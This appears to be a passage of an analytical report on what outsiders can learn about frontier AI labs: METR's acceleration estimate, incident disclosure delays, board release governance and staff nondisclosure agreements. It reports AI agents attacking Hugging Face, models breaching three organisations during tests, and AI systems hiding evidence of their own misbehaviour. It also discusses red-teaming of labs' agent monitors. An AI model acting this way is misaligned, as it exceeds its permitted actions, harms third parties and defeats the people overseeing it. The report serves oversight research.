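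The third row in the table is an example of what an outsider can estimate from public numbers. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's figure for merged code and applied standard economic models. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher produced, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He notes that this is his own opinion, that some colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did. Outsiders cannot easily test his assumption about code quality because the code is private.

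A 12-fold gain for individuals can fit with a company that moves less than twice as fast. Let *s* be the share of the work that AI speeds up and *k* how many times faster that share becomes. If the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

If AI speeds up half the work 12-fold and leaves the other half alone, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.042), or about 1.85 times. Even an infinitely fast assistant could not raise it above 2. The one-half share is hypothetical, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the real one. Factors such as waiting for experiments to run and shortages of computing power or data could hold back the rest of the work.

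METR looked for bottlenecks of this sort and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a bigger part.

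### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, published before METR's figure, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR says its figure is higher because it counted newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with an interval that runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models matter more for judging whether Anthropic jumped ahead once or was now moving consistently faster. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged. He had always been sceptical of that reading but considered it valid. He thinks it no longer holds once the internal models are on the chart.

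Outsiders need scores from a lab's most recent models to tell a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress. Suppose, as an invented example, that scores used to rise by 10 points a year. One lab's scores jump 5 points and then keep rising at 10 a year. Another lab's scores don't jump, but start rising at 20 a year. After six months both labs are up 10 points. After a year the first is up 15 and the second 20. If neither lab has released any of its models from the last six months, outsiders have only the earlier scores, which are the same for both, while each lab's staff can already see which pattern theirs is following.

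The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the acceleration is visible only if you count internal models. That is a slight overstatement, since Anthropic had already reported 1.7, but people who follow this closely had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's finding is a little more credible because it went against the team's expectations.

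### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and to say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the removed items are hard to describe without revealing their contents.

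Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, gave a fuller explanation in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said he thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing it.

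The argument about a roadmap is reasonable. If a change in training made Anthropic's models improve twice as fast, publishing it would help every competitor. But the same argument would justify withholding nearly any interesting fact about how a lab does research, and here it also serves the company's commercial interest.

METR warned that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal for questions this important. METR's team also disagreed, and only "most" of those on the project came to believe in the rough doubling.

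The redactions weaken some claims more than others. The estimate of 1.9 was published with an interval and alternatives, so a critic can argue about the method. The claim that no bottleneck is in sight is much harder to assess because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers are left with METR's statement that it looked and its admission that it kept changing its mind. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it published only the part of the argument it was allowed to make and that the full case is stronger. That may well be right, but readers cannot check it.

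Anthropic's interests could have pushed the result in either direction. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Faster progress might please investors but alarm regulators, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. METR also has an interest, since donors may give more readily if they think the danger is near. In August it announced commitments of around $71 million, partly to track AI that improves itself. Neither interest is a good reason to dismiss the finding, but it would help if someone with no stake in the matter saw the full 100 pages. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees.

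Anthropic was also late to report on its internal use. In its August risk report, which covered February to July, it estimated that research had sped up less than twofold. METR, which had also read a private version, judged that the public one understated the acceleration. McCandlish promised a further report from Anthropic within weeks.

### How long incidents took to come out

When something goes wrong with a model inside a lab, the public usually learns of it from the lab or from a victim. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The public learned of the attack on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced it. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

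Hugging Face disclosed the attack in five days, which is quick for a company, and it deserves credit for that. But for the first nine days nobody, including OpenAI, had established whose agents were responsible. That delay came from a failure to notice, so a rule requiring prompt disclosure would not have shortened it.

Anthropic's case took longer to become public. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

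The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that Anthropic's 186-page report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its previous rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The incident involved a faulty safeguard rather than an agent out of control, but it shows how long a lab can go without noticing a problem in its own systems.

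| Event | When it happened | Who told the public | When | Time from the start of the event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim | 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | 20 July | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research in full reports | 26 August | 46 days after the attack began |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
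| A gap opens in one of Anthropic's classifiers | Lasted eleven months | Anthropic, in its risk report | 14 August | At least 11 months |
| Anthropic finishes training Model 2 | July 2026 | METR | 5 November | 3 to 4 months |

The last row describes an ordinary event inside the lab, not an incident, and a company has no duty to announce every model it trains. It is in the table because outsiders learned about it roughly as late as they learned about the break-ins.

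The delays in the last column are a poor basis for ranking the companies. The five-day delay in the top row reflects how quickly Hugging Face spoke up, and OpenAI may have had other incidents that harmed nobody outside the company and took longer to emerge. A long delay can also mean that a lab went back through old tests and reported what it found, and punishing labs for that would discourage them from looking.

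### Incidents nobody can count

The table contains only incidents that somebody noticed and then disclosed. The expected number of disclosed incidents is

disclosed = total × *d* × *p*

where, as with stolen weights, *d* is the chance of detection and *p* the chance of disclosure after that. Suppose a lab has disclosed four. If half of all incidents become public, there were probably about eight. If one in ten does, there were probably about forty. Outsiders see the four and have no reliable way to estimate either chance, so four disclosures fit with both totals.

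Outside observers know a little about *d*, and it isn't reassuring. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring, with a similar result. Both labs deserve credit for agreeing to these tests. The vulnerabilities were real, though a skilled attacker looking for them will find more than an agent that strays by accident. METR also warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and said that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. If agents can hide what they have done, *d* will be lowest for the most serious incidents.

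If there were two separate lists of incidents, the total could be estimated with the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish. Similarly, suppose a lab's monitoring detects 20 incidents, outside victims report 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The monitoring caught half of the incidents that victims reported, so it may have caught half of all incidents, which would make the total about 40.

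Outsiders can't do this today because they have neither list in full. Labs do not publish everything their monitoring detects, and some victims keep quiet or never notice. The method also assumes that the two lists are independent. An agent skilled enough to avoid the lab's monitoring may also avoid the victim's, which would make the estimate too low. Incidents that stay entirely inside the lab, such as an agent tampering with an experiment, have no outside victim to report them.

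A lab could give outsiders better evidence by testing its monitoring with planted misbehaviour and publishing the results. If its monitors caught 45 of 50 planted cases and 9 real incidents, outsiders could estimate that about 10 real incidents had occurred. The estimate would hold only for the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought to plant, and the lab would have to publish the failures as well as the successes.

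## Board deliberations and release decisions

Frontier labs describe in some detail how they decide whether to release a new model, keep it inside the company or test it further, but they publish very little about how they made any particular decision.

OpenAI has the most explicit procedure, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff test a model for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or judge the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

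The advisory group has less power than this sequence suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without its participation. The Future of Life Institute has advised OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group. Leadership may reasonably need to act without advice in an emergency, when waiting for the group to meet could delay an urgent fix, but that doesn't justify overriding its advice without telling anyone outside the company.

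OpenAI records its advisory group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. The company promises to publish its reasons for each major release, though it may redact or shorten them. It has not promised to publish the group's dissents or how often leadership rejected its advice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes stricter reviews since the Hugging Face attack and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that OpenAI held back. It adds that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Readers can't tell from this wording which decisions either body looked at.

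Outsiders can't be sure who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Under the versions of Anthropic's policy in force before February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decided whether to go ahead. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. GovAI reports that version 3.0 requires approval from both the board and the Trust when a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument attractive. No refusal by either body has become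 public.

Google DeepMind has published the least about who makes release decisions. The February 2025 version of its safety framework assigned approval of plans for dangerous models to corporate governance bodies "such as" two DeepMind councils "and/or" a Google compliance council. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found it unclear which internal body can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. They recommended a clear decision-maker, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those concerns matter for the grades the reviewers gave, but much less for this finding, because anyone can check whether Google has publicly named such a body. One may still exist and work well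 inside the company.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Usually unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Full results |
| Advise | Safety Advisory Group | Staff and outside experts | Safety councils | The advice, and who disagreed |
| Decide | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the earlier policy | An "appropriate" governance body | Why a release was delayed |
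| Overrule | Safety and Security Committee, board | Board; also the Trust in marginal-risk cases | Unclear | Whether it has happened, and what the body was told |

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-documented board decision at a frontier lab is OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four of the six directors of the nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI removed him. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring him back under a mostly new board.

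The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that his conduct had not required his removal. They also found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI did not publish the evidence, including the statements that the old board had considered misleading. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

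Anyone reading only the summary would have thought the dispute had nothing to do with how OpenAI released its models. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, told the TED AI Show podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor responded by citing the review's conclusion on safety. Both could be right, because directors may dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust without thinking any particular product is dangerous. Some of what Altman told them may still have been about safety.

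According to the journalist Keach Hagey (2025), who reported on the events for her book *The Optimist*, Altman told the board that a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reports that the directors learned from an employee, not from Altman, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. If these accounts are accurate, even directors with the right to ask had trouble finding out whether the company was following its own release procedure, and an outsider who could only read the procedure would have had no way to tell.

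More came out through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, filed in 2024 against the company and Altman, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable purpose. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email. He also said that much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people concerned.

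Sutskever's testimony supports both sides of the argument because it showed that the board had a long, detailed complaint behind its one vague phrase, but that part of the complaint was second-hand. Outsiders learned this only after nearly two years, through a lawsuit Musk brought over an unrelated grievance.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, shortly after disbanding its Superalignment team, which had worked on making future AI systems follow their intended goals. According to Carrier Management (2024), the committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safety practices over 90 days. Altman was an early member but had left by September, when Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter became chair. OpenAI declined to explain why Altman left the committee.

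OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on 20 conditions. Under these, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and can require safety measures, including halting a release. On safety and security matters, the company's own directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

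Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that regards OpenAI's restructuring as a loss for the public, reviewed the 20 conditions in September 2026. Its members had the legal training and the motive to find breaches, but they could confirm only five conditions as met. They marked eight more as "presumed" met, usually because no sign of a breach had become public. They called three potentially breached and the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

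Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee doesn't simply approve every release, but it would be stronger if outsiders knew which models were involved, how long the delays lasted and what had worried the committee.

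OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee a right of approval, the board resolution that defines its authority, or the company's interpretation of which decisions count as "safety and security". A narrow interpretation could remove a whole class of decisions from the committee's authority without outsiders noticing. *Not For Private Gain* also found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety".

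Outside observers also do not know whether anyone told the committee about the events that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber test on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the attack. If nobody told the committee, it had little chance to use its power to halt things that week.

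When Not For Private Gain wrote its report, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the conditions required a second such director by late October. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and the committee. He will also attend company board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment should give the committee more expertise and another member with no duty to the company's shareholders. His votes will presumably be private, like those of the other members.

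### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

For years, outsiders knew about the Trust mainly from Anthropic's own descriptions. In 2023 the company said that five trustees with no financial stake would eventually elect most of its board. It also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but it did not disclose how large that majority had to be.

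Anthropic had to disclose much more because it planned to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus was public by 26 October 2026, when *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Holding back a good model will be expensive for a company with commitments that large.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Trust holds another special share, which gives it no money but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

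The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on one seat. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders, among whom the founders have the majority, elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. In a dispute with the founders over a release, the Trust could therefore count on three of the seven votes. The seventh director would decide, and the Trust could not replace that person without the committee's consent.

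In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Cornell professor Sarah Kreps told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

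A reader can now work out who would win a vote at Anthropic. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the trustees have ever objected to a release, and securities law does not require it to.

### What the law forces out

Lawsuits produce the most revealing material, because witnesses testify under oath and lawyers can demand old emails. But the questions depend on the plaintiff's complaint, a judge may seal documents, and a company that nobody sues discloses nothing this way. Kolter's figure of two delays came out in a case about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

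The attorneys general can see more than the public can. OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly, and California's office may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but the content of the meetings is private. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. It had published none by September 2026, though the first was due soon afterwards. The conditions don't require the report to list the committee's decisions, so it could omit every delay and still comply.

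Securities law is strict about only some facts. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be liable for their losses, so what Anthropic says there about voting power deserves more trust than a blog post. Its risk warnings need more careful reading. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 of them over 93 pages, beginning with a warning that Anthropic's models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". That warning is an admission because it includes the words "have in the past". Companies include many other warnings in such documents because naming a risk protects them if it materialises, and these warnings tell readers little about how likely the risk is.

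A company with shares listed in the United States must announce its chief executive's departure within four business days, but need not give the reasons. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must describe the disagreement. If OpenAI had been listed in 2023, it could still have explained Altman's dismissal with one vague phrase, but it might have had to explain why Toner and another director left days later. The disagreement rule covers only directors, so it would not apply to an Anthropic trustee who quit in protest.

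Unlike the public, shareholders of Delaware corporations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, can ask to inspect board minutes if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Boeing shareholders used this right to get board records after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware court relied on those records in letting their case proceed, noting that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety.

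| Route | What the company must reveal | Who sees it | What can stay private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawsuit | Evidence relevant to the claims | The other side, and the public unless a judge seals it | Legal advice, unrelated decisions |
| Attorney-general conditions (OpenAI) | Yearly report on its mission, answers in meetings | The public sees the report, officials the answers | The committee's decisions |
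| Share offering and listing | Voting power, major risks, directors' resignations over disagreements | Everyone | Minutes, advice, disagreements among directors who stay |
| Shareholder's request for records | Board minutes and papers | The shareholder, often under a confidentiality agreement | Most emails and informal discussion |

### Does the case for secrecy cover results?

Boards keep their discussions private so that directors can admit doubts, change their minds and hear bad news from staff. Evidence for this argument comes from the US Federal Reserve, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members then voiced disagreement less often. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea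 Prat, 2018) found that less experienced members conformed more but also came better prepared, and concluded that the net effect was positive. So publishing a discussion has a drawback, though perhaps a modest one.

Those studies concern transcripts. The Federal Reserve also announces each interest-rate decision immediately and names the members who voted against it, and members still dissent. A lab could likewise publish the result of a release decision without publishing the discussion.

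Legal privilege gives a company a second reason for secrecy. It protects confidential communications with lawyers, and a company that publishes its lawyers' advice may lose that protection. Musk had sued OpenAI about a week before the WilmerHale summary appeared, so releasing the full findings could have given his lawyers useful material. But privilege does not protect the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981). It would not cover, for example, the fact that a board reversed its chief executive once in a year.

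The objections to publishing results are weaker but real. Publication might reveal to a rival that a model is in trouble, though waiting six months to publish would mostly solve this. A committee that knew outsiders were counting its formal delays might also avoid ordering any, and instead keep asking for more information until the launch slipped. Kolter's testimony suggests that this informal route is already more common, so a useful count would have to include it.

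Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI must present any material changes in the framework to its Safety and Security Committee and publish them, with its reasons, within 30 days. It could report on a similar schedule when the committee delays a release or leadership rejects the advisory group's advice. Kolter gave the number of formal delays in open court without revealing who had argued for what.

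## Nondisclosure agreements and what staff can say

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's board came from people who had left it or were testifying under oath. Ordinary employees also know things that system cards leave out, such as which tests the lab cut short and which warnings managers ignored. Their contracts limit what they can tell outsiders, who rarely get to read those contracts.

### What each kind of term forbids

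A confidentiality clause, also called a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), forbids staff to reveal non-public information, whether flattering or damaging. People usually agree to it when they join, and it still applies after they leave. Someone bound only by this clause can still call the company reckless, as long as they don't reveal non-public information to support the claim.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company. It can cover true statements and opinions based only on public information, so a former employee might break it by publicly agreeing with a critical newspaper article. Companies usually ask for it when someone leaves, often in return for severance pay.

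An equity-linked exit term penalizes employees who refuse to sign an exit agreement or later break it. Frontier labs pay staff partly in shares or similar stakes, which employees earn over several years. Under such a term, they can lose the equity they have already earned, called "vested" equity, or the chance to sell it. A threat to block sales is serious at an unlisted company, where staff can normally sell only when the company arranges a sale.

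Suppose an employee knows that a lab skipped half of its tests for biological weapons risk. A confidentiality agreement stops her from saying so, but she could still say that she doesn't trust the lab's biology testing, and outsiders could draw their own conclusions. A non-disparagement clause would stop her from saying that too.

Labs have good reason to require confidentiality, since they need to protect their know-how. That reason doesn't justify non-disparagement agreements, because staff can criticize a lab without revealing its secrets.

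### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing its exit agreement. His refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and not to reveal the promise itself. Those who declined could lose all their vested equity. The next day Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. A few days later Piper published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. She also published messages in which the company pressed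 departing staff to sign within days.

OpenAI reversed its position that week, telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause unless OpenAI had promised not to criticise them in return. The Irish Times' *OpenAI creates committee to monitor safety of its artificial intelligence models* (2024) reported the reversal the following week. Outsiders don't know how many people had such mutual agreements. Senior staff are the most likely to have negotiated one, so the release may not have covered some of the people who knew most. Confidentiality duties stayed in force for everyone.

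Because signatories could not mention the agreement, outsiders could not distinguish a former employee who was bound to keep quiet from one who was content. In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. It quoted two of them, Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, giving safety as the reason. A reader at the time could not tell whether the others had no complaint or feared the consequences of making one.

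In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved conduct that was still legal. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" for staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline lets staff report concerns to the company, but the letter was about concerns the company already knew of and had not acted on.

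In July 2024, the Washington Post reported on a whistleblower complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to a reward for reporting to the SEC and required them to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations, so the complaint concerned restrictions on staff, not the safety of any model. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports. The SEC does not normally confirm or deny its investigations, and outsiders have no good way to find out what came of the complaint.

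In a letter from Senator Schatz's office, senators also asked whether OpenAI itself followed the practices it required of its suppliers, which were to have non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels. Altman said that summer that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former staff.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged this in July 2024, and said that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could mention the terms. He said that anyone who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns. Anthropic disclosed the terms only after critics raised the matter online.

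### Meta goes to an arbitrator

OpenAI says it never used its power to cancel equity. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, and the Future of Life Institute cites this in its assessment of the company. The best-documented case involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, who left in 2017 with a severance agreement. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses the company's leaders of misconduct, including in their dealings with China. Meta called the book false and out of date, and took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court.

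The day after publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller. A month later she testified to a US Senate subcommittee. The clause failed to keep her claims secret, but it stopped her from answering journalists' questions about them. The dispute was about her contract, not whether her claims were true.

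Her book has little to do with the safety of frontier models, but a researcher at Meta with a similar clause now knows that the company will use it, even years later.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

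All three had argued for keeping models' chains of thought readable. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni had circulated a proposal that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the attack. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

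OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given that access for work and had asked the IT department to remove it. OpenAI answered in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with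 an outside evaluation group. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers was justified. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding a leak of its model designs, and disappearing messages destroy evidence that might have proved the researchers innocent or guilty. The three say they never received written reasons. An employer may keep quiet about a dismissal to respect privacy, to avoid a lawsuit, or because its case is weak. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which asked it to preserve readable reasoning and keep working with outside auditors. As Mowshowitz argues in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety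 Researchers*, it would have said this whether or not it agreed, so the statement is almost no evidence of its views.

Other dismissals have led to similar unresolved disputes. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

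The effect on other staff does not depend on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but the fear is plausible because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can only guess how to avoid doing the same. The three asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has published part of such a rule, under which employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures.

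METR is part of the embedded programme that OpenAI announced in November, which partly answers the researchers' worry that the company would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. California sued OpenAI later that month, and according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

### Who speaks, about what, and how late

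Former employees speak more freely than current ones, especially if they can risk losing money or a career. They also tend to be unhappy, so outsiders hear too much from financially secure critics and too little from junior staff who need their income. Praise from people who aren't allowed to criticise a lab is weak evidence, even if they mean it.

Staff opinions reach the public far more easily than facts about what happens inside the labs. While still employed at OpenAI, Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so. More than a thousand lab employees signed a letter in July 2026 calling for slower development. This openness deserves credit, and few industries would tolerate it, but outsiders cannot learn from these statements what happened in a particular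 test. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the general danger of losing control of AI, but his count of incidents came from the company.

What staff can say also depends on permission to publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was considered suitable to publish. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, gave constraints on publishing as one reason for leaving OpenAI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

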